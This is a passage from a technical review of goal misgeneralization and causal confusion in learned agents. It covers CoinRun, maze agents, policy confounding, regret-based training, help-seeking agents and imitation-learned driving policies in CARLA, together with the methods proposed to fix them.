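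Researchers don't always use the terms consistently. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent trained on a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent got stuck when the goal or the lava was somewhere else, which the work calls goal misgeneralization. That term would fit if the agent had reached the old corner and stopped there, because it would still have been able to navigate. An agent that gets stuck on the way has lost that ability.

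Other policies have several goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and that the agents' choice of goal was often inexplicable. The researchers suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues. The definition scores each trajectory separately, so it can handle a policy whose goal changes between runs, but it works less well for a goal that changes during a run.

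Orseau and colleagues tested this with a system that set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. It scored 64.5 as a device and 92.1 as an agent with a single goal. Lower scores are better, so the calculation strongly favoured a device. When they allowed the goal to change at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), the agent score fell to 30.3, which favoured an agent instead. Langosco and colleagues did not allow the goal to change in their gridworld calculation, so an agent that fetches one key after another could look like a device if the candidate goals were only single squares.

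The intended calculation can also fail when nobody has thought to list the policy's real goal. This could not happen in the gridworld, where the list included every accessible square. In the colour and shape experiment, the obvious candidates were "reach yellow things" and "reach lines", but some agents seem to have looked for whatever was bright in one of the three colour grids. Without that goal, the agent mixture may give the trajectory such a low probability that a purposeful policy looks like a device. It is worse if a listed goal fits well enough to seem right. An agent that relies on the green grid would seem to seek yellow things as long as its only other option was a red line, and the error would appear only when someone offered it a green line.

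### The wall that the agent walked through

In CoinRun, an agent that aims to move right and one that aims to reach the end wall behave the same way as long as the wall stops them. Langosco and colleagues separated these two goals by making the wall permeable. An agent seeking the wall should stay there or come back after passing through. Instead, the agent kept moving right and passed through the wall 100% of the time (n = 114).

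The training algorithm also provides a second source of evidence, a value estimate trained alongside the policy. It predicts how much reward will follow from the current image and helps the algorithm judge the policy's moves. The researchers compared this estimate across 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a visible coin and some without. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the policy continued right, away from that position.

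An engineer who inferred the agent's goal from the value estimate would therefore have concluded that the goal was the wall, and would have been wrong about what the agent did next. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the policy and the value estimate had learned different proxies. They warn that a policy could go wrong in this way even if its value estimate were correct.

The test rules out the wall as the policy's goal, but it doesn't show whether the policy had a goal at all, because a habit of pressing right would also have taken the agent through the wall.

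### Evidence from inside the network

If behaviour leaves the goal uncertain, researchers can examine the network. Mini and colleagues did this with the maze agent and found they could partly redirect it by changing one of 32,768 internal numbers. The edit worked best for targets near the route to the top right corner.

They also took the values of the eleven channels that follow the cheese from one maze and inserted them while the agent was choosing a direction at a fork in another. This avoids inventing values that the network might never produce. The agent's most probable move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the first maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The difference is good evidence that the channels affect the agent's choice mainly through the position of the cheese, though the 11% shows that they also carry some other information.

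To compare edits, the researchers calculated the average probability per step that the agent would stay on the path to a chosen square. In 13 by 13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network probably has mechanisms for finding cheese that the researchers didn't identify.

In another experiment, the researchers recorded the network's internal values in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it. Subtracting the difference between the two while the agent was choosing its moves made it much less likely to go towards the cheese, but adding the difference didn't make it more likely to. They also built a similar edit for the top right corner. Adding it drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it didn't drive the agent away.

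These edits show that the network's representation of the cheese helps determine the route, which watching the agent could not establish. But they don't fully separate capability from goal. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese values often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. The edit may therefore have stopped the agent from seeing the cheese without changing how strongly it would pursue cheese it could see.

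It is also unclear how well such methods will work on other networks. Mini and colleagues found the eleven channels by inspecting 128 by eye. Rajcic and Søgaard tried a more general approach. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. They argue that networks can achieve the same goal in so many ways that their weights share no common pattern, although they concede that the type of classifier might explain the failure. Their result is evidence against a universal goal detector, but not against the edits to the maze agent, which tested how one network used its internal values.

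Some policies are simple enough to read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* uses a policy in the form of a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. The agent's dependence on fixed positions was visible in the tree before anyone moved the goal or the lava. A network that steers a car from camera images can't be read this way. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tries to combine evidence from language models' behaviour in a navigation task with a search of their internal values for maps and plans.

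### Does talk of goals add anything?

A sceptic might accept all these observations but still object to the word "goal", because calling 209 the robot's goal may only restate in more human terms that it drove there.

Rajcic and Søgaard strengthen this objection by arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measure shows only how well a chosen model fits a system. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its run is consistent with all three. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for finding it, so an observer can't tell a mouse that is searching from one that is wandering at random.

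Two measures from 2024, both of which Rajcic and Søgaard criticize, deal with some of these cases but still depend on the researcher's choices. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) measures how well one can predict a policy by assuming that it achieves a certain score on a goal and is otherwise as random as possible. A policy gets no credit for a goal it can't affect, so this measure handles the maze without cheese. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) compares how likely a policy is under two ways of generating policies, one of which favours goal-directed policies. The researcher has to choose the goal in the first measure and the two ways of generating policies in the second. Orseau and colleagues openly accept this kind of dependence and call their probability subjective.

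The best reply to the sceptic is that knowing the robot's goal lets us predict what it will do in new cases. A record of its route shows only that it took the east corridor to 209. If its goal is to reach the lamp, it should take the west corridor when the east one is blocked, and it should park at 211 when someone moves the lamp there. These predictions could prove false, so attributing the goal to the robot claims more than the record does.

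Brown and Young provide evidence that such predictions can succeed. They predicted held-back choices from one score per object, and also tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their model for the second task used 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, although each agent's network had 4.8 million parameters. A version fitted only to agents trained on one goal also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two goals in sequence. Merely restating past behaviour could not have produced these predictions, though they were imperfect and the study covered one type of network and one training algorithm in small mazes.

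Rajcic and Søgaard accept this practical use of goal-directedness measures, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. Whether a goal is a real property of the network remains in dispute, but a tester who wants to know where the robot will park doesn't have to settle that. The objection is still a reason for the tester to publish the list of candidate goals and the habits used for comparison, since a different list could give a different answer.

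### Why finite tests leave some proxies standing

Langosco and colleagues compare the problem to inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. Some ambiguity about the reward function is harmless; for example, doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. Ambiguity is harmful when two goals call for the same behaviour in every situation observed so far but different behaviour in some other situation.

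The robot's training jobs were ambiguous in this way, so success in them was not evidence for one goal over the other. A test can therefore provide evidence against a proxy only if the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour there.

In CoinRun, moving the coin gave strong evidence that the agent's goal was not the coin, and making the wall permeable gave strong evidence that it was not the wall. But "move right", "get as far as possible from the start" and "keep pressing right" still predict the same behavior, because every level runs from left to right. A level that doubled back to the left might distinguish them, but more levels of the same kind would not.

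No finite set of tests can exclude every alternative goal, because one can always invent a goal such as "reach the coin in these levels and the wall in all others". We reject such a goal because it is needlessly complicated, not because any test result counts against it. Orseau and colleagues show how to build a preference for simpler goals into the prior, by halving a goal's weight for every extra bit needed to describe it. But a goal that is simple for people to describe may not be simple for a network to learn. "Go to whatever is bright in the red grid" is an odd instruction for a person, but it may be easier for a network to learn than "go to the line".

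## Why does training leave the wrong goal in place, and what removes it?

Training leaves a proxy goal in place when a policy that pursues it loses little or no reward. This is obvious in CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level during training. But agents also learn proxies when training contains enough information to reject them. In the shield game, the agent trained in short episodes collected some apples, got a point for each, and never got a point for a shield. Shah and colleagues note that this was enough to tell the two goals apart. The agent still learned to overvalue shields, because doing so worked well for the first 25 steps.

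### Proxies that are easier to learn

Langosco and colleagues expect a network to learn a proxy when it is easier to learn than the intended goal. The proxy may depend on simpler features, or on features that the network is biased toward learning. An agent can learn to move right without recognizing a coin, which takes up only a few pixels of the screen. The agent may also encounter the proxy more often than the intended goal, as with the keys in Keys and Chests.

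They compare this to evolution, which selects for leaving descendants but has produced people who care more about food and love. They also cite earlier work which found that training on a proxy reward often helps an agent with limited experience or computing power earn more of the true reward.

It is easier to use these reasons to explain a failure than to predict one. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their account shows only that training could produce either goal, and that predicting which one would require a better understanding of how networks generalize.

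A goal an agent has already learned can also interfere with learning the next one. Brown and Young model this by assigning a value to each feature of an object, such as its colour or shape, and simulating how training changes these values. In their model, each stage of training makes roughly the smallest change that the new goal requires.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent reliably reaches an object once the values of the object's features add up to 1. Training on a red ring raises "red" and "ring" from 0 to 0.5 each. If the agent then trains on a red cross, "red" already contributes 0.5, so "red" and "cross" each need to rise by only 0.25. The final values are 0.75 for red, 0.5 for ring and 0.25 for cross. The agent now values the ring more than the cross, even though it trained on the cross last. Reversing the two stages would reverse this preference.

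In Brown and Young's real agents, too, changing the order of training could significantly change the agent's final preferences when two goals shared a feature. By the same reasoning, retraining the delivery robot in new buildings may teach it little about door numbers if the lamp still marks the right door in most of those buildings, because following the lamp already earns nearly all the reward.

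### Habits that create their own cues

CoinRun's designers put the coin and the wall together. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows that a policy can also create a spurious correlation through its own regular behaviour, an effect called policy confounding.

Their main example is a small maze in which the agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, but can remember it. The agent has to walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end. It gains 1 for reaching the right goal, loses 1 for reaching the wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each step.

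Early in training, the agent wanders, so its location reveals nothing about the signal. Later, it consistently takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. From then on, its location reveals which signal it saw, so the network can drop the signal from memory without losing reward.

To test this, the researchers added a patch of ice that pushed the agent from one path to the other. Agents trained with proximal policy optimization, the algorithm used in CoinRun, could then no longer choose the correct goal. The ice moved them only to places they could have reached in the original maze.

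The researchers define the problem by comparing two rewards for being at the green goal at step 8, where L₈ is the agent's location:

R^π(L₈ = green goal) = +1

R^π(do(L₈ = green goal)) = ±1

The first line describes what happens under the trained policy π, which goes to the green goal only after a green signal. In the second line, "do" means that someone has placed the agent at the green goal regardless of the signal, so the reward may be +1 or −1. The link between location and reward therefore depends on how the policy behaves.

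An agent can start relying on this kind of cue late in training. In all three small environments tested, the agent's performance on the altered version rose and then fell as it settled on one route, while its performance on the original version stayed high. An engineer watching only the training reward would have missed the decline.

More varied experience helps. A deep Q-network (DQN) is an algorithm that learns from a store of past experience, including that of earlier versions of the policy. Agents trained with it performed optimally in both versions of each environment. But when the store held only the last 10,000 experiences instead of 100,000, performance in the icy maze fell. Having the agent keep taking a random action 10% of the time helped even with the small store.

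With proximal policy optimization, replacing 20% of the agent's actions with random ones prevented the decline in the icy maze. Random actions weren't enough in another environment, where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a door. That agent had learned to treat its position in the corridor as a sign that it already had the key.

It is debatable whether the agent on the ice has a wrong goal. It walks competently to one of the two goals but has lost the information about which signal it saw. Under the condition set by Shah and colleagues, this could be a capability failure, because the task requires remembering the signal. The environments are also tiny, and Suau and colleagues leave open how often the problem occurs in realistic ones. They do cite earlier studies in which agents relied on timers, their own posture or their previous actions. The follow-up *Breaking Habits* (2025)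 adds that most work on spurious correlations in imitation learning concerns cases where the agent plays no part in creating them.

### When conflict cases are too rare to matter

A policy that fails every conflict case in training may still lose very little reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this as a theorem, using a stricter version of their definition of a distinguishing level. They call a level C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return for the true goal. The return is the total reward for a level, with later rewards counting for less, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

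Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment. The remaining levels are non-distinguishing, so pursuing the proxy loses no return there. Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to maximize the average return over the training levels, but no real training run finds the exact maximum. The researchers therefore assume that training may produce any policy whose average return is within ε of the best.

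If α ≤ ε, training may produce a policy that is optimal for the proxy in deployment but falls more than β × C short of the best possible return for the true goal (Theorem 1).

For example, suppose that 1% of training levels are conflict cases, the tolerance is 0.01, 90% of deployment levels are conflict cases and C is 0.8. In training, a policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in 99% of the levels. In the other 1%, it can lose at most the full return of 1. Its average loss is therefore at most

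0.01 × 1 = 0.01,

which is within the tolerance. In deployment, the same policy can lose more than 0.8 in each conflict case, so its average loss is more than

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

If a perfect policy earns 1 in every level, this policy earns less than 0.28. In the lamp example, a robot that followed the lamp would fail about one extra job in a hundred during training, which an engineer could easily mistake for ordinary error.

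Like the proof by Friedl and colleagues, the theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not that it is likely. It also suggests two remedies. The first is to include more conflict cases. If they made up 5% of training, the same policy would lose more than 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, which exceeds the tolerance. The second is to optimize more precisely, which reduces the tolerance. This seems weak in practice, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that much longer training made agents slightly more robust in one of their environments.

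### How many conflict cases are enough?

Langosco and colleagues largely removed the failure in CoinRun by placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels. They didn't test a smaller share, so fewer levels might have been enough.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues later trained agents in three kinds of maze on a 15 by 15 grid. They varied the share of conflict cases from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. Their ordinary training method was domain randomization, which draws levels at random from a fixed distribution.

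| Environment | Proxy goal | Share of conflict cases that was enough in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Move right | 2%, the smallest share tested above zero |
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the dish | About 1% |

With too few conflict cases, the agents kept their skill but pursued the proxy.

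These figures don't provide a safe percentage for other systems, because the required share differed about tenfold across the three mazes even though all three used the same type of network and learning algorithm. The figures are also approximate because the tested shares were widely spaced.

Agents may learn the right goal for part of a maze before they learn it for the whole maze. The researchers tested some agents in 122 versions of one maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. Agents trained with more conflict cases or a better training method succeeded for more of the positions.

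Another approach is to let the goal vary a little around its usual position during training. In the cheese maze of Langosco and colleagues, this worked only when the cheese could appear in quite a large region. In the CoinRun experiments by Shah and colleagues, placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to learn to collect it wherever it was. The two studies used different games, algorithms and networks, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

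Sometimes developers can remove the wrong goal by lengthening the training episodes instead of designing new levels. In the shield game, Shah and colleagues extended the episodes from 25 steps to 100, so the agent experienced a world without monsters. It then behaved almost exactly like an agent trained on 200-step episodes.

However, developers have to guess in advance which features need to vary. Shah and colleagues consider this the main difficulty, since many features stay fixed throughout training and nobody thinks to change them.

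An agent could instead keep learning after deployment, but it might learn only after doing damage. Shah and colleagues show this with an agent that earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. As the agent got better at chopping, it cut down nearly all the trees, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent cut down every tree and could never recover.

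### Choosing training levels by regret

Developers can also use a second algorithm to look for levels where the policy is doing badly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure this by regret, which is the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return that the policy gets:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here π is the policy, θ is the level and V is the expected return for the true goal. The first term on the right is the return of the best possible policy, π′. A maze policy that always goes to the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there and high regret when the cheese is elsewhere.

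One proposed solution is to train for minimax expected regret. An algorithm called the adversary chooses levels to maximize the policy's regret, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to minimize this worst-case regret.

Theorem 2 states that any policy within ε of the best solution to this problem is also within ε of the best possible return in deployment. The proof assumes the policy can observe the whole level. A single policy could then act optimally in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has regret of at most ε for any mix of levels the adversary could choose, including the mix in deployment. In the earlier example, such a policy would lose at most 0.01 instead of possibly more than 0.72.

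If the adversary looked only for low return instead of high regret, it could choose unsolvable mazes, from which the policy would learn nothing. These mazes have zero regret because even the best policy fails in them. The researchers confirm that training against the lowest return can leave the wrong goal in place when some levels offer little return to any policy.

In practice, training can only approximate this solution. One of the methods that the researchers tested, robust prioritized level replay, works as follows:

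1. The adversary draws new levels from the ordinary training distribution.
2. It runs the current policy in them and estimates the regret in each level.
3. It keeps the levels with the highest regret in a store of fixed size.
4. The policy trains on levels from the store, and the adversary updates its estimates of their regret.
5. The process repeats, and levels that the policy has mastered gradually give way to harder ones.

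Suppose the lamp hangs over the wrong door in one training building out of a thousand. A robot that follows the lamp would rarely see that building in ordinary training. This method would keep the building in the store because the robot fails there, and would send the robot back until it learned to read the door number.

The second method, known as ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels and estimates the regret of the new versions.

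Both methods generally helped. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods produced the right goal when 1% of levels were conflict cases, while ordinary training needed about 10%. ACCEL with an exact calculation of the best possible return performed best. It was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share of conflict cases tested, down to one in 100,000 levels. Even with no conflict cases in the original distribution, ACCEL could succeed if its edits could create them.

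The best possible return is usually impossible to calculate outside small mazes, so the researchers also tested a practical estimate, which subtracts the current policy's average return in a level from the highest return achieved there so far in training.

This estimate failed in Keys and Chests. The conflict cases had ten keys and only three chests, so the agent was unlikely to get a high return by chance. Suppose each chest is worth 1 and the agent has never opened more than one in a given level. If it now opens one on average, its estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, although the true regret is close to 2. The adversary would then discard a level the agent needed to practise.

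In this environment, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training, and its greater flexibility seems to have added to the problem. The failure is serious because the estimate is least reliable when the agent has never achieved the intended goal in a conflict case, which is especially likely for an agent with a strong proxy goal.

Even when the regret estimates are accurate, the approach also depends on two assumptions about training. The first is that the simulator can produce levels where the proxy and the intended goal conflict. Developers don't need to know what the proxy is or which levels expose it. But if the simulator always draws the lamp over the right door, the adversary can't find a level where following the lamp leads to the wrong one.

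The second assumption is that the reward is correct in conflict cases. With the green-light camera described earlier, a robot at the wrong door would have no measured regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such unusual situations.

The proof of Theorem 2 also requires the robot to see the whole building at once, which a real robot can't do. A weaker version of the theorem covers this case by allowing for the smallest regret that a single policy could achieve with limited information.

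### Inferring the goal without new rewards

A company may be able to record what its robot sees in new buildings but not score what it does there. ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) is designed for this situation. Armstrong and colleagues tested it on CoinRun, where it achieved the highest of the scores described earlier.

The ACE agent first trained on levels with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, receiving no reward, and saved images from the first 50 time steps. The algorithm compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

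Armstrong and colleagues used these candidates in two ways. A "prudent" agent pursued the average of the two and collected the coin in 65.42% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. To train a second agent, a person compared one image for each candidate and chose the one that showed the correct goal. The agent then trained on the new levels for 100,000 time steps with the chosen candidate as its reward, and collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. It also turned back for the coin that the standard agent left behind at the end wall.

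The paper calls this a more than fourfold improvement because it compares how far the two agents beat the random program. That ratio overstates the improvement, since the standard agent barely beat the random program. The increase of 12.57 percentage points over the standard agent is more meaningful.

The method also needed more than the original training data. Both agents had access to levels from the test distribution, and the better one needed a person to choose the goal. That choice was easy because one of only two candidates was right. The person could choose "get the coin" only because the algorithm had proposed it. Armstrong and colleagues tested the method in only one game, so it is unclear how often the right goal would be among the candidates.

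### Asking an expert for help

A robot that has learned the wrong goal could still avoid some failures by asking for help in unfamiliar situations. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one agent with the coin at the end of each level and another with the coin in random places. The second agent chose the next move whenever the first asked for help.

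The researchers first made the agent ask for help when it was unsure what to do. For example, it might ask when the probability of its preferred move fell below a threshold based on its training levels. They tried five such measures of uncertainty in 1,000 levels. All five improved on the agent's performance without help, and none differed significantly from the others.

However, the agent usually asked too late. It seldom asked when it reached a coin in the middle of a level, but often asked after it had reached the wall at the end. This makes sense if its goal was to move right, because it would have no reason to doubt its next move until the wall blocked its way. Uncertainty about the next move can therefore reveal a lack of skill without revealing a wrong goal.

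The researchers then used an anomaly detector, a program that learns what normal data look like and flags unusual examples. It worked better when it monitored the agent's internal values than the raw images, but still only about as well as requesting the expert's help at random times. Random requests did significantly better than the measures of uncertainty. The researchers suspect that random requests brought the expert in earlier, before the agent had passed the coin.

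To test whether better timing was possible, the researchers trained two more systems directly on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. Training on test levels would be unrealistic in most applications, but both systems far outperformed the other methods. The system given the raw images asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The system given only the agent's internal values asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the expert's choice of jump often mattered.

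Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal values didn't represent the coin. This fits the earlier finding that the coin made no discernible difference to a CoinRun agent's value estimate. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied did represent the cheese, perhaps because the cheese moved around within a small area during training, while the coin always stayed in the same place. Trinh and colleagues' evidence is not conclusive, because it comes from the network's second-to-last layer, and earlier layers might have contained information about the coin that this layer had lost.

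Shah and colleagues suggest instead keeping several policies that all fit the training data and calling a person when those policies disagree. If one policy follows the lamp and another reads door numbers, they will disagree in the forty-first building, even if each is confident. But this can work only if the group includes policies with both goals. Training with different random seeds may not produce both, since Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that some goals turn up in very few training runs. Requiring all the policies to agree could also make the robot call for help too often.

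*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a benchmark for comparing methods of deciding when to hand over control. It covers several domains and uses simulated experts. The agent can't interact with an expert during training, but afterwards it must handle both new conditions and expert interventions, much like a delivery robot that first encounters a misplaced lamp after deployment.

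## Do learned driving policies follow such cues?

Learned driving policies do follow spurious cues, at least in simulators. The cues rarely change the car's destination, but they can affect when it brakes, whether it starts moving again after a stop and how it steers through a bend. Most of the evidence concerns behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, in which a network learns from recordings to predict what an expert driver did at each moment, without being given the driver's reasons.

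### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) introduces the problem with two imagined policies that learn from the same driver. One sees the full view from the driver's seat, including a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked.

When a pedestrian steps into the road, the driver brakes, and the dashboard brake light stays on until the driver releases the pedal. In the recordings, the rule "brake when the light is on" is right almost every time, and it is much easier to learn than recognizing pedestrians. On the road, however, the light comes on only if the policy brakes, so a policy that follows this rule doesn't stop the car. The policy trained with the dashboard masked had to learn to respond to the pedestrian, and it drives well.

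The first policy treats an effect of braking as its cause. De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, though causal confusion is now the more common term. The "do" notation from the icy maze makes the error precise:

P(brake | light on) ≈ 1

P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake | do(light off))

The first line describes the recordings. The second describes what would happen if someone switched the light by hand, which would not change the driver's braking. The expert's behaviour creates this cue, whereas in the icy maze the agent's own regular behaviour created it. The cue becomes useless once the policy takes control of the pedals.

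The dashboard example is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues tested the mechanism in five standard control tasks, including the Atari game Pong. They trained pairs of policies with identical networks on identical demonstrations. One policy in each pair also received the expert's previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a number in a corner of the screen. Experts often repeat their previous action, so it is a good predictor of the next one.

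All the policies predicted the expert's actions in held-out recordings almost perfectly. When they acted for themselves, the policies without the extra information approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. The others needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, the policy with the extra information predicted the held-out actions better but played worse.

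An earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, which de Haan and colleagues reanalyse, shows the same pattern. Two policies learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and one of them also had a record of the car's recent positions.

| | With position history | Without position history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
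| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with more information predicted the expert better but drove little more than half as far as the other policy. This is probably because recent positions reveal what the driver was just doing, and the policy learned to continue it. Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the result, because it would have made the held-out predictions worse. This comparison is weaker evidence than the games, because it doesn't show which part of the history the policy used.

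### Finding out which inputs matter

More recordings of the same kind can't show whether the light or the pedestrian causes the braking. De Haan and colleagues therefore propose targeted interventions, which work as follows:

1. An algorithm reduces each observation to a list of n separate variables, such as the position of the ball in Pong.
2. Each variable may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, which gives 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. A single network learns to act with any of these sets while the other variables are hidden.
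3. The researchers run the policy with different sets and record the total reward. Alternatively, they ask the expert what to do in situations where the sets lead to different actions.
4. A linear regression estimates how much each variable helps, and the researchers keep the best set.

The 30 variables used for Pong can form more than a billion sets. The regression makes the search manageable by assuming that the variables' contributions are additive.

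In the two simplest tasks, the method identified the true causes within tens of trial runs. In Pong and one other Atari game, it matched a policy that had never received the previous action. Asking the expert was less successful and didn't work in the Atari games.

This method would be difficult to use in a car. Step 3 requires either an expert who can answer questions about dangerous situations or trial runs with policies that may be using the wrong cue. Step 1 requires variables that each describe one thing, and performance fell when the researchers deliberately mixed the variables. They tested the method only in simple synthetic tasks. Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, consider it impractical for driving because its complexity grows exponentially with the number of variables.

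### The car that stays stopped

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) report a similar problem in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their policies sometimes stopped, for example at a red light, and then did not start again. The misleading cue was the car's own speed.

If a recording has ten images per second and the driver waits 30 seconds at a light, the car's speed is zero in 300 images, and the driver presses the accelerator only in the last. A policy that never accelerates from a standstill would be right in 299 of the 300. Its average error would be very low, but the car would never leave the junction. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

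The researchers counted a test drive as an inertia failure if the car stood still, without using the throttle, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. They trained policies on 2, 10, 50 or 100 hours of driving, and the share of inertia failures rose with the amount of training data. In most test scenarios, 10 hours gave the best overall results. The researchers attribute this to additional recordings mostly repeating common behaviour, such as waiting, so that the data's variety grows more slowly than its volume.

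To correct the policy's misuse of speed, Codevilla and colleagues trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the camera image as well as to drive. This encouraged it to use visible evidence, such as traffic lights and free road ahead, instead of depending on the measured speed alone. Masking the speedometer, as in the dashboard example, wouldn't be a good remedy because a policy needs to know its speed to decide whether to accelerate or brake.

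The table shows the percentage of successful drives on the NoCrash benchmark, where a drive fails if the car has a significant collision or runs out of time.

| Traffic | Training town: without speed estimate | Training town: with speed estimate | New town and weather: without speed estimate | New town and weather: with speed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 97 | 66 | 90 |
| Regular | 72 | 83 | 54 | 56 |
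| Dense | 28 | 42 | 13 | 24 |

These figures cover all failures, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from fewer inertia failures. The researchers still saw some cars fail to restart.

Random seeds mattered here too. Codevilla and colleagues compared two policies that differed only in their seed. One was more likely to hit other vehicles, while the other tended to stop even when there was no danger. Training runs with the same data can therefore produce different driving habits, though this doesn't show that the two policies had different goals.

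Samsami and colleagues point out that using more throttle reduces inertia failures but makes collisions more likely, so they measure both. Their method reduces a top-down view of the scene to 128 variables and keeps those whose past values help predict the car's speed, which left only two. They report at least 75% fewer inertia failures and 30% fewer collisions than earlier methods. However, a variable that helps predict speed does not necessarily cause it. The test can identify true causes only if the 128 variables include everything that influences the speed. If they left out the pedestrian, for example, the test could mistake the dashboard light for a cause.

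### Steering for the next point on the route

Many newer CARLA policies receive their route as a series of target points, map positions in the centre of the lane about 30 metres apart. Older policies typically received commands such as "turn right at the next junction". *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) investigates why policies with target points stay on their route so well. This was surprising because small steering errors should add up until the car is somewhere its training recordings never covered.

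TransFuser, a driving policy that uses a camera and a laser scanner, was trained once with target points as its route information and once with commands. In two towns excluded from training, the version with target points completed 84% of its route on average, compared with 56% for the version with commands. The version with target points never strayed from the route, while the one with commands strayed 0.86 times per kilometre.

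To find the reason, the researchers forced cars out of their lane. The policy's planned path then bent towards the nearest target point. The expert in the recordings had always driven through these points, so steering towards them had always been correct. When the next point was near, steering towards it brought the car back to the centre of its lane and cancelled its accumulated errors.

When the point was far away, perhaps beyond a bend, the same habit made the car cut the turn and enter the opposing lane. The researchers show this for two different policies at night in a town that was new to both. One of them, TransFuser, also draws a map of the road around the car, and in this scene the map was quite accurate even though the planned path didn't follow the road.

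Jaeger and colleagues suspected the step between perception and planning. TransFuser averaged its description of the scene over the whole area around the car, which discarded information about where things were. They replaced the averaging with a transformer decoder, a network component that can select features from particular places. They also tried augmentation by adding training images from a shifted and rotated camera, paired with the correct path back to the lane.

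| Route information and design | Augmentation | Driving score | Route completion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands, original design | No | 32 | 56 |
| Commands, original design | Yes | 35 | 54 |
| Target points, original design | No | 39 | 84 |
| Target points, transformer decoder | No | 43 | 93 |
| Target points, transformer decoder | Yes | 49 | 90 |

The new decoder reduced collisions with fixed objects from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre, and augmentation reduced them further to 0.10. In CARLA, these objects stand only outside the lanes, so the cars were keeping to their lanes much better. The driving score is route completion multiplied by a penalty factor for collisions and other infractions. The driving scores are less certain, because their standard deviation between training runs was as high as 9 points and the decoder alone added only 4.

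With further changes, the new policy scored 69 on the Longest6 benchmark in 2023, where the best earlier policy had scored 58. But the cars drove below 35 km/h, their lanes contained no static obstacles, and the target points were exactly where the map put them. Jaeger and colleagues warn that real maps and positioning may be less accurate.

### What later systems do

The shortcut remained after these repairs. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (*LEAD*, 2025) started from a later version of the same policy and found two frequent failures, even in clear weather with little traffic. If the target point was far away or in an unusual position, such as behind the car in a roundabout, the policy failed to plan a coherent path. If the point was in the next lane, the car steered aggressively towards it and ignored obstacles and other vehicles. It did the same when the point was inside an obstacle.

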